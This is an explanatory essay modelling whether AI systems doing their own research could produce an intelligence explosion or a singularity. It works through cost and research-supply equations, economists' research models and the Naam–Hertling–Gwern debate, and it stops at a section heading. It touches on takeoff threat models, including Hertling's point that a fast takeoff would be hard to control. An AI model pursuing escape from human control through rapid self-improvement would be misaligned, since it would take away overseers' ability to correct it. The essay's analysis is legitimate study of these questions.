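# The cost of producing intelligence, and whether self-improving AI could reach a singularity

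## The question: what a smarter machine costs and what it gives back

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. Writers on AI have discussed it since the early 1960s, mainly because it might keep accelerating. If each system helps produce a better successor in less time than the last one took, advances that would have taken years could take months or less. Such a large, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress is called an intelligence explosion. Whether one would happen depends on how much research it takes to reach each higher level of machine intelligence and how much research machines at a given level can do.

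The question became practical in 2026, once AI systems were doing a measurable share of AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

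### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
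3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (People designed this one, and it is a better designer than they are.)
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The process has to repeat between steps 3 and 4. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the one before.

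The first three steps are nearly true by definition, but the fourth is not, because "could design a better machine" doesn't specify how long the design takes. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine does research a thousand times as fast as the team that built it, but the next improvement takes a million times as much research as the last one did. The machine then needs a thousand times as long as the team did, so if the team took ten years, the machine takes ten thousand. There is no explosion in this case, even though steps 1 to 3 all hold.

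So the argument must also assume that the improved machine can do the research needed for the next improvement in a reasonable time, and that this stays true for many rounds. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as the key issue in Good's thesis and calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement comes from using a gain in intelligence to search for more. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or something else in the loop becomes a bottleneck.

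In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could teach the baby Newton how it was made and ask it for a "far more economical and larger machine". In the 1965 paper, Good answered the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

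These guesses cover the price of building a machine, but not how much research it takes to find out how to build it, or how that amount changes from one generation to the next. The closest thing to the missing premise in the 1962 essay is an editor's note at the end, which suggests that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research. Good's argument leaves open the possibility that designing better minds is another such problem.

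### Discovery, training and running

The guesses about double the price mix different senses of "cost," which is easy to do. An AI system has at least three costs, and they behave differently.

Discovery is the work of finding out how to build the system, which includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments and throwing most of the results away. A developer does this work once and can use what it learned in every later system. Training is the computation that turns a design and a body of data into a working model. It has to be repeated for each new model, and it takes time as well as computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, a single run can now take three months or more. Running is the computation the finished system uses whenever it does anything, so its cost grows with the number of copies and how long they run.

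One of these costs can fall steeply while another rises. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But finding those algorithms took years of research, and the total of that research can only grow, so a fall in training costs doesn't by itself show that intelligence is getting cheaper.

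The total cost function, C(I), is the cumulative research work needed to reach intelligence level I, measured in years of work by a standard researcher. It covers only discovery; training and running systems affect the loop separately. The computing power needed to run a system determines how many copies a given stock of computers can support, and therefore how much research the copies can do. Training takes up computing power and delays each new generation. Experiments are part of discovery but use computers as well as labour. C(I) includes the labour and leaves the computing power for experiments as a separate input, as in the models of Cunningham and colleagues.

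### A loop that gains speed and one that loses it

The other quantity is the work supply, W(I), which is the rate at which AI systems of level I deliver research work, counted in standard researchers and including all copies. A system can raise W(I) by being smarter, faster, or cheap enough to run in more copies.

C(I) is a running total, so the work needed for the next step is the total at the next level minus the total at this one. Dividing that work by the work supply gives the time the step takes. In two hypothetical loops, machines do all the research, starting with the work supply of 100 researchers and a first step that takes 100 researcher-years. In the first loop, each step takes twice as much work as the one before, while each new level triples the work supply. In the second, each step takes three times as much work as the one before, while each new level doubles the work supply.

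| Step | First loop: research needed (researcher-years) | First loop: researchers' worth of work | First loop: time | Second loop: research needed (researcher-years) | Second loop: researchers' worth of work | Second loop: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 100 | 12 months |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 8 months | 300 | 200 | 18 months |
| 3 | 400 | 900 | 5.3 months | 900 | 400 | 27 months |
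| 4 | 800 | 2,700 | 3.6 months | 2,700 | 800 | 40.5 months |

In both loops, research gets harder at every step and the machines get better at doing it. The loops differ in whether the difficulty of the research or the ability of the machines grows faster. If both tripled at each step, every step would take twelve months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same contrast using a "reproduction number", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they weaken. The threshold doesn't have to be at human-level capability or any other particular level. Fast progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, because the speed may come from other sources,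 such as more spending on computers. Crossing it may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strengths of the feedbacks can change as AI improves, so a loop may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

The table counts steps but doesn't show how big they are, which can mislead. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh considers a system whose every improvement is half the size of the last. If it first gains half of its starting intelligence, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, its intelligence will never more than double, no matter how many times it improves itself or how quickly.

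### Shapes of growth

C(I) could rise gently or steeply, and a few standard shapes cover most of the proposals.

Growth is linear when each step adds the same amount. If every extra level of intelligence takes another 100 researcher-years, C(I) is linear. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power. If the total research needed rises as the square of the level, doubling the level takes four times as much research, and if it rises as the cube, eight times as much. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, as when each extra level doubles the total research. Logarithmic growth is the inverse of exponential growth, so each extra unit of output requires doubling the input.

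| Input | Logarithmic (doublings from 1) | Linear | Polynomial (square) | Exponential (powers of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,294,967,296 |

The functions x² and 2ˣ are equal at x = 2 and x = 4, but at x = 32 they differ by a factor of about four million. A short run of early data may therefore not be enough to distinguish quadratic from exponential cost. Exponential cost is equivalent to logarithmic progress. If each extra level doubles the total research required, then a thousand times as much research yields about ten more levels.

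The same words describe progress over time. A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes equally long to double. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and is squared every period grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100,000,000, but it is still finite on any given date.

Singular growth is more extreme and would pass every finite level before some finite date. Walsh gives the example of 1/(1 − t), where t is time. It equals 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and rises without limit as t approaches 1. The exponential 2<sup>t</sup> only reaches 2 at t = 1. All singular growth is super-exponential, but Ord shows that some super-exponential growth is not singular, and argues that much recent modelling has confused the two.

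Researchers in the field use the same terms to mean different things, which accounts for some of the disagreement among them. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for super-exponential growth or for a process with no humans in it. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for years of progress squeezed into months, which need not involve anything infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use the same phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Walsh explains what a mathematical singularity is, but uses "technological singularity" for growth that is merely exponential. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines an explosion as a rapid rise far beyond human level and a singularity as an infinite change in finite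 time. Hutter's usage is safer, because evidence against a singularity may not be evidence against an explosion.

### What a singularity in a model predicts

The best-known argument for a singularity assumes a form of growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Hutter quotes a version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI systems do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time, and they run faster after each doubling. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series is complete after four years. The first loop in the table of steps is similar. Its times add up to three years, by which point it would have passed every level.

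The twentieth doubling in Yudkowsky's series would have to happen in about two minutes, during which people or machines would have to design faster chips, manufacture them and install them. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the same rule still applies is wrong.

A model of human population growth also had a singularity, and its date passed last month. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. According to Time's report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that this would literally happen. Still, the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, as IBTimes UK recounted in *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Around 1993 the real population began to fall behind it, partly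 because birth rates had dropped. Since a population cannot be infinite, the equation had to stop working by that date at the latest.

Ord reads singular models of AI in the same way and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something the models leave out must prevent it. Chan and colleagues suggest this could be the need to solve some problems in sequence or the limits on hardware speed. Hutter also expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but adds that today's computers are so far from those physical limits that the world could change enormously before computers reach them.

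This is why "nothing can become infinite" is a weak objection to an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that a singular curve may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities, because so much of the increase happens near the end. The objection would be strong if the limits were only slightly above the capabilities of present systems. How far up the curve holds depends on how C(I) and W(I) change as intelligence increases.

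## How a cost function determines the path of growth

### From two functions to one equation

The total cost function C(I) and the work supply W(I) together determine how fast intelligence grows. The derivation is short if machines do all the research and every improvement takes effect immediately.

1. In a short time dt, systems of level I deliver W(I) dt of research work.
2. Raising the level by a small amount dI takes C′(I) dI of work. C′(I) is the slope of the cost function, or the price of a little more intelligence at level I.
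3. All the work goes into improvement, so C′(I) dI = W(I) dt.

Dividing both sides by C′(I) dt gives the growth equation:

dI/dt = W(I) / C′(I)

There is a simpler way to write this. C is a running total of research work, so it grows at the rate at which the machines deliver work:

dC/dt = W

In this form, the quantity that grows is the total cost of research. The level I matters only because it links that cost to the supply of work.

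One more unit of work takes a time of 1/W, so getting from a total of C₀ to a total of C₁ takes ∫ dC/W between those two values. Growth is singular if an infinite amount of work fits into a finite time, which happens exactly when ∫ dC/W from C₀ to infinity is finite. (This assumes that intelligence has no ceiling and that no finite amount of research buys an unlimited amount of it.) Mathematicians call this Osgood's test, after W. F. Osgood's 1898 paper. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, state it for any equation dy/dt = b(y) with b positive, and add that the value of the integral is the time at which the singularity occurs. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) treats the test as well known.

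Two rules from *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) often make the integral unnecessary. For this loop, a singularity requires the ratio W/C to grow without limit, which roughly means that the work supply W must rise faster than in proportion to the total cost so far, C. A sufficient condition is that W grows at least as fast as C<sup>1+κ</sup> for some fixed κ above zero, however small.

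If W rises in proportion to C, every doubling of C takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. If W rises as C<sup>1.5</sup>, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only a finite time.

W also depends on things outside the loop, such as how many computers a company has bought by a given date. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues cover this case with an equation of the form dy/dt = a(t) b(y), where a(t) would be the outside multiplier. Growth is singular only if ∫ dy/b is smaller than the multiplier added up over all time. A steadily growing stock of computers therefore can't create a singularity in a loop that would not otherwise have one, although it can make growth very fast. But a shrinking input can prevent a singularity. A loop with W = C<sup>1.5</sup> that starts from C = 1 becomes singular after two years if the multiplier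 stays at 1. If the multiplier instead halves every year, it adds up to only about 1.44 years of work at the original strength, which is less than the two years needed, so growth never becomes singular.

### Polynomial and exponential costs

The simplest assumption is that the supply of work is W = I, so a system twice as intelligent does twice as much research in the same time. If the total cost of reaching level I is C = I<sup>k</sup>, the growth equation becomes dI/dt = I<sup>2−k</sup>/k. Every path in the table starts from I = 1, and one unit of time is how long the starting system takes to do one unit of work.

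| Total cost C | Growth equation | Path of I | Time to reach I = 10 | Time to reach I = 100 | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √I (k = 1/2) | dI/dt = 2I<sup>3/2</sup> | 1/(1 − t)², singular at t = 1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| I (k = 1) | dI/dt = I | e<sup>t</sup> | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| I<sup>3/2</sup> (k = 3/2) | dI/dt = (2/3)√I | (1 + t/3)² | 6.5 | 27 | 92 |
| I² (k = 2) | dI/dt = 1/2 | 1 + t/2 | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |
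| I³ (k = 3) | dI/dt = 1/(3I) | √(1 + 2t/3) | 149 | 14,999 | 1.5 million |
| e<sup>I</sup> | dI/dt = I/e<sup>I</sup> | roughly log t | 2,490 | about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>431</sup> |

Growth reaches a singularity for any k below 1 and is exponential for k = 1. For k above 1, it eventually follows t<sup>1/(k−1)</sup>, which is slower than any exponential. With an exponential cost, intelligence grows very slowly.

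If W = I, a singularity requires the cost of each further gain in intelligence to fall as intelligence rises. When C = √I, for example, a small gain at level 100 costs a tenth of what the same gain costs at level 1. This looks like a demanding condition for AI research to meet, and it would be a serious objection to a singularity if W had to equal I. But a system at twice the level might do ten times as much research, because it has better ideas and also runs faster or in more copies.

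Suppose that W = I<sup>w</sup>. The growth equation becomes dI/dt = I<sup>1+w−k</sup>/k, and growth is singular exactly when w is greater than k. With the cubic cost C = I³, which gave slow progress in the table, intelligence grows linearly as 1 + t/3 when w = 2, exponentially as e<sup>t/3</sup> when w = 3, and as 1/(1 − t/3) when w = 4. The last case becomes singular at t = 3, even though the marginal cost of intelligence is a hundred times as high at I = 10 as at I = 1.

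Both functions can also be exponential. If C = e<sup>aI</sup> and W = e<sup>bI</sup>, then

dI/dt = e<sup>(b−a)I</sup>/a

When b is greater than a, the right-hand side grows exponentially with I, and growth is singular. When b equals a, intelligence grows linearly while the research total and the work supply both grow exponentially. When b is less than a, intelligence grows logarithmically.

In one of the two hypothetical loops with 100 researchers' worth of machines, each step doubles the research needed and triples the work supply, so W rises as C<sup>1.58</sup> and growth is singular. In the other, those two factors are swapped, and W rises only as C<sup>0.63</sup>. The growth equation puts the accelerating loop's singularity at 1.7 years instead of three, because in the equation every fraction of an improvement helps with the research immediately. In the step-by-step version, the machines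 had to finish a whole level before they got any better at research.

An exponential C therefore rules out a singularity only if W rises too slowly to match it. This would be the case if W were any fixed power of I, for example, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The argument against a singularity also needs a premise about the work supply, which may be harder to defend than the premise about cost.

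### The economists' research equation

Many recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, it is

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is software quality, the amount of AI research or performance that a fixed stock of computing power yields with current algorithms and data. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Ord uses economists' nicknames for these effects. "Stepping on toes" is the duplication and poor coordination that make twice as many researchers less than twice as productive, which puts λ below 1. "Fishing out" is the exhaustion of easy ideas, which makes β positive.

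With a fixed number of researchers, fishing out prevents even exponential growth. Feedback enters through E, which Chan and colleagues make proportional to A under full automation, when AI systems can do every task in AI research without human labour. This is natural if A measures how efficiently a system of a given ability runs, because doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many copies. If A instead measures how efficiently developers can train a system to a given ability, a higher A brings better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues keep the proportionality in that case but call the assumption "potentially questionable".

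Jones's equation is the same model as dC/dt = W. Moving the power of A to the left-hand side gives

A<sup>β−1</sup> dA/dt = E<sup>λ</sup>

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A<sup>β</sup>/β. This quantity is the total cost function, with A in the place of I, and the right-hand side is the work supply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does the same integration and finds that A<sup>β</sup> grows with cumulative research, net of duplication. With E proportional to A, the work supply is proportional to A<sup>λ</sup>. Since A is proportional to C<sup>1/β</sup>,

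W ∝ C<sup>r</sup>, where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to research. The exponents β and λ correspond to k and w in the power-law examples, so growth is singular when r is above 1, exponential when r equals 1, and slower than exponential when r is below 1.

C and W must both count work net of duplication. If λ is below 1, a thousand people working for a year achieve less than a hundred people working for ten years, so the number of raw researcher-years needed to reach a given A depends on how many people work at once.

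Tadepalli explains the threshold in terms of doublings. If r is above 1, doubling the cumulative research more than doubles the supply of automated labour, which is more than enough for the next doubling of research. If r is below 1, each round of progress adds less labour than the next round requires.

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and the infinitely many after that would take less than two more months.

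Papers write the threshold in different ways, which makes their numbers easy to confuse. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the combined equation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also uses a sum that has to exceed 1, and notes that other researchers write the condition as the fraction λ/(1 − φ), where φ is 1 − β. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the separate feedback loops. In this simple case, those are 1 − β, for the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones, and λ, for the effect of better AI researchers. The sum and the ratio both pass 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ widely. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the sum is 1.3.

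A singularity in this kind of model doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's version, AI systems do a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. One return measures how fast greater efficiency multiplies the automated workforce, and another measures how fast that limit relaxes as the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The smaller of the two replaces r, and growth is singular if it stays above 1.

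### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a version of the growth equation with different names. To get the rate at which intelligence grows, Bostrom divides "optimization power", the work that goes into making a system more intelligent, by "recalcitrance", the work needed for one more unit of intelligence. Optimization power is W, and recalcitrance is C′(I).

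Ben Hoffman turns this into equations in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Hoffman treats intelligence as a kind of optimization power and assumes that the system's own work eventually far exceeds that of the people who built it, which amounts to setting W = I. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth, as in the row C = I in the table of costs. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is linear, as in the row C = I². If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I², and growth is singular. The total cost in that last case is log I, so each tenfold increase in intelligence takes the same amount of extra work.

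In Hoffman's version, a singularity requires declining recalcitrance, but only because that version sets W = I. With the cubic cost and w = 4, recalcitrance rises as the square of the level, and growth still reaches a singularity. A critic who shows that intelligence is getting harder to improve has shown that C′ is rising, but must also compare C′ with W to rule out a singularity.

Recalcitrance, the work required per unit of progress, is also easy to misjudge from a graph of progress over time, because the graph doesn't show how much work was done. Hoffman reports that Bostrom offered Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, as a possible example of increasing returns. Hoffman replies that the industry also seems to have put increasing resources into improving chips, so the trend may reflect rising effort.

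### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Jones's equation makes W a power of C, so any growth faster than exponential reaches a singularity. Ord considers a more general rule, dA/dt = f(A), where the rate of progress can depend on the current level, A, in any way. Super-exponential growth requires f(A)/A to increase without limit. A singularity requires the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, to converge. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and it is Osgood's test again. Replacing A with I and f with W/C′ turns the integral back into ∫ dC/W. For either kind of growth, f must also stay positive at every level, or progress would stall partway.

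Some functions meet the first requirement but not the second. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

If dA/dt = A log A, the solution is A₀ raised to the power e<sup>t</sup>, where A₀ is the starting level. This double exponential overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at all times. Multiplying the growth rate by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, also without a singularity. However, dA/dt = A (log A)², or even A (log A)<sup>1.01</sup>, does produce a singularity, because the integral that gives the time A takes to become infinite converges.

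A growth path with a singularity can be far behind one without a singularity at a given date. For example, growth at the rate A log A is double exponential and never becomes infinite in finite time, while growth at the rate A<sup>1.001</sup> satisfies the blow-up condition. If both paths start at A = 10, the double exponential reaches about 10<sup>148</sup> at t = 5. The singular path reaches about 1,500, barely more than an ordinary exponential, and its singularity is almost a thousand time units away.

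Ord suggests one way AI research could follow something like A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord later discovered that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting a "technological singularity", preferred this form because it avoids getting infinite knowledge out of a finite world. The range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow (though much wider if progress comes in discrete steps), and Ord concedes that either fishing out or stepping on toes could easily push a loop out of it. The example matters more because it shows a limitation of Jones's equation, which allows only powers and so treats every super-exponential process as singular, whatever the data look like.

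### What measured returns can settle

Even perfect measurements of r at the levels of AI that exist so far couldn't show whether growth would be singular. That depends on whether an integral that runs to infinity converges. Any finite range contributes only a finite amount to the integral, so whether it converges depends entirely on how r behaves beyond the measured levels.

If a loop has W = √C until the research total reaches a million times its starting value of 1, returns are 0.5 and the growth rate of the total falls from 1 to 0.001 over 1,998 units of time. An observer would conclude that growth was dying out. But if returns then rise to 1.5 and stay there, the loop reaches a singularity 2,000 units later. Conversely, a loop can accelerate at first and never reach a singularity. If W = C² until the total reaches 1,000 and W = 1,000C afterwards, the growth rate rises a thousandfold in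 about one unit of time and then stays constant, so the total grows exponentially, though extremely fast.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about testing. They prove that if capability I grows at least as fast as aI<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than I₀<sup>1−p</sup>/(a(p − 1)), where I₀ is the starting level. If it grows no faster than aI<sup>p</sup>, with p at most 1 and a bounded, it never reaches infinity. They propose that developers estimate p from logged data and use it to certify that a runaway won't happen. The theorems are correct, but they require the bound on growth to hold at every sufficiently high level of capability, and a log covers only the levels already reached. Their use of physical limits on power, heat and bandwidth is more promising, since the laws of physics also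 apply to systems nobody has built. They still have to assume something about how much capability each unit of computation would add at levels not yet reached.

The bound also shows that a singularity may be too far off to matter in practice. If I₀ = 1 and growth is initially 10% a year, a singularity occurs within 20 years when p = 1.5, but the bound only guarantees one within 1,000 years when p = 1.01.

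Ord still treats accelerating returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and diminishing returns as limited evidence against one. The trend in the returns matters too. Noise makes the two cases harder to tell apart near the threshold. If the research total grows about a thousandfold, r = 1.05 raises its growth rate by 41% and r = 0.95 lowers it by 29%. Such small changes over so much research would be easy to miss with today's rough measures of AI progress.

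Chan and colleagues note that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1 in a real loop. An intelligence explosion depends only on how quickly AI gets through the levels below those limits. The time to get from one level to a higher one is the integral of C′/W between them, so nothing beyond the higher level affects it. Even if measurements can't establish whether growth is singular, they can help estimate that time, as long as r doesn't change much between the two levels.

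## The claim that rising difficulty by itself prevents a runaway

According to the growth equation, a self-improvement loop slows down only if difficulty rises faster than the machines' supply of research. People often argue that an intelligence explosion will slow down because better minds must be harder to design, but this leaves out the supply of research. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam made the best-known version of the argument in two 2014 essays, with a worked example and a chart that both depend on an unstated assumption about that supply.

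### Naam's two essays

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes godlike almost at once by designing better and better successors. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a hard takeoff, each AI designs a smarter one in less time than its own design took.
2. Most interesting real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. (Naam's examples come from chemistry and route planning.)
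3. Designing minds is probably a problem of this kind, so a mind of intelligence 2 is more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1.
4. Each AI therefore improves on itself by less than the one before did, and nothing takes off.

Suppose that difficulty rises as the square of intelligence and that a team builds an AI twice as capable as the whole team. Naam first wrote that this AI could design a successor only 70% as capable as itself. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam had divided by the square root of two instead of multiplying by it. In the corrected essay, the successor is 40% more capable than its designer, the next one gains 19%, and the gains keep shrinking until the total improvement levels off at one doubling.

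The follow-up essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, includes a chart in which a reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted the same process for several kinds of difficulty. The curves levelled off unless difficulty was linear or very close to it. Naam concluded that "almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs".

A simple rule reproduces the corrected figures. The human team is at level 1 and the first AI is at level 2. Every generation takes the same time, an AI at level I does I times as much work as the team did, and the work needed to design an AI is proportional to the square of its level. An AI at level I therefore designs a successor at level 2√I, so the levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4.

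If difficulty rises as some other power k, the same rule gives a ceiling of 2<sup>k/(k−1)</sup>, which is 8 for k = 1.5 and 2,048 for k = 1.1. An AI that levels off at 2,048 times the ability of the team that built the first one hasn't run away in Naam's sense, but that ceiling is not very reassuring.

### Where the ceiling comes from

This rule has a ceiling only because each AI has to design its successor from scratch. The first AI took 4 units of work to produce, and it can do 8 units in a generation. If it starts from nothing, those 8 units produce a successor at level √8, or 2.83. If it builds on the research that produced it, as any human team would, the total is 12 units, which is enough for level 3.46. Later generations reach 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6, and the gain per generation slowly rises towards 2 levels.

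The growth equation gives this steady growth when C = I² and W = I. Each gain is a smaller percentage than the last, as Naam says, but the absolute gains don't shrink. So Naam is right that there is no runaway in this case, but wrong that progress tops out.

The absence of a runaway comes from a different assumption, that an AI twice as intelligent does exactly twice as much research. That might be reasonable for one mind on one computer. But suppose that a mind at level I does I times as much research, that its better software lets the same computers run I times as many copies, and that it earns or designs its way to I times as much computing power. The work supply is then I³. With the cost still at C = I², and the same unit of time as in the earlier table of costs, the results are:

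| Work supply W | Growth equation | Path of I | Time to reach I = 10 | Time to reach I = 100 | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | dI/dt = 1/2 | 1 + t/2 | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |
| I² | dI/dt = I/2 | e<sup>t/2</sup> | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| I³ | dI/dt = I²/2 | 1/(1 − t/2), singular at t = 2 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |

Difficulty is the same in all three rows. Even Naam's start-from-scratch rule no longer has a ceiling when W = I³, and the levels run 2, 5.7, 27 and 279.

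### The replies from Hertling and Gwern

Another novelist, William Hertling, agrees with Naam that there won't be a hard takeoff and gives a further reason: improvements need testing. Suppose the first AI takes up 10,000 computers and there are 1,000 ideas to try, each needing ten hours of training and two hours of tests. With no spare computers to run the trials in parallel, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years.

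Naam argued that the first AI smarter than a person would be no match for the tens of thousands of people whose work went into it. Hertling agrees about the first AI but argues that software can be copied widely. There are perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand very strong human chess players, while millions of computers can run a program that beats them. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. At that point, 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies, or one copy 10,000 times as fast. Hertling calls this a soft takeoff and thinks its results would be just as hard to predict or control.

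The same trend shortens Hertling's testing delay. If 100 copies could run at once, the 1,000 trials would take five days instead of 1.4 years, provided the AI hasn't grown in the meantime.

The cheaper computers in Hertling's argument act as an outside multiplier on W in the growth equation. They change Naam's quadratic case from steady to exponential growth, with the level eventually doubling every 18 months, but they can't produce a singularity. Naam's chart leaves out this general progress in hardware, as the follow-up essay acknowledges.

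Gwern objects more broadly to the assumption that resources are fixed. If each AI gets the same amount of computation, its gains may well converge on some limit. But the same relationship also means that each doubling of intelligence needs more computation than the last, and an AI that can get more computation needn't slow down. This objection is correct, but it leaves open how fast an AI could get more computation. If it had to wait for new data centres, the takeoff wouldn't be almost instant.

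Gwern also calls Naam's requirement of "escape velocity" a straw man, since neither Good nor the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that intelligence had to increase forever. A runaway train can get away from its operators without approaching the speed of light. The criticism seems a little unfair to Naam, who was answering a passage in which Vinge describes smarter and smarter entities arriving "on a still-shorter time scale".

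### What Naam's side can answer

The I³ in the table is a high estimate. A more capable mind probably takes more computing power to run, and if it takes I times as much, I³ falls to I² and growth is only exponential. Copies also interfere with one another. If a hundred copies do only ten times the work of one, this alone also reduces I³ to I². With both corrections, W is I<sup>3/2</sup>, the level grows as (1 + t/4)², and Naam's conclusion holds again without any change to the difficulty.

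Naam can also argue that difficulty rises more steeply. If C grows exponentially with I, a work supply that grows as a fixed power of I can't keep up. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, Naam appeals to NP-hard problems (for which no known algorithm is fast in every case), where exponentially more computing power brings something like linear progress. Dvorsky suggests that massive parallelism could make up for this. It could if the number of processors kept multiplying, but if C = e<sup>I</sup>, a one-off thousandfold increase adds only about seven levels.

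Two real cases are supposed to show the slowdown. One is "Eroom's Law", the exponential decline in the productivity of drug research. It is good evidence that research can get harder very quickly. But a new drug doesn't make chemists better at finding the next one, so the case is relevant to C but hardly to W.

The other case is Intel, which does have a loop. As Naam describes it, tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores work on designing better processors, which then help design the next generation. Yet the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. This is the better example, and anyone who expects an explosion has to explain it. It is probably because faster processors speed up only part of the work. Intel can't copy its best engineers onto the new chips, so their part takes as long as before. Intel is therefore stronger evidence about loops in which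 people still do much of the research than about full automation.

Baumbart's chart defines intelligence as the "ability to do A.I. R&D", which makes W equal to I by definition. This seems to answer the complaint about copies, but it also means that copies and extra computers count as intelligence, so premise 3 becomes a claim about how hard it is to double total research capacity. The comparison with chemistry gives no reason to think that each doubling is more than twice as hard as the last, since one way to double capacity is to buy as many computers again. In the I³ example, the total cost of research capacity rises only as its 2/3 power, which is also nonlinear, but in the direction that helps a runaway.

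### Roth's toy model

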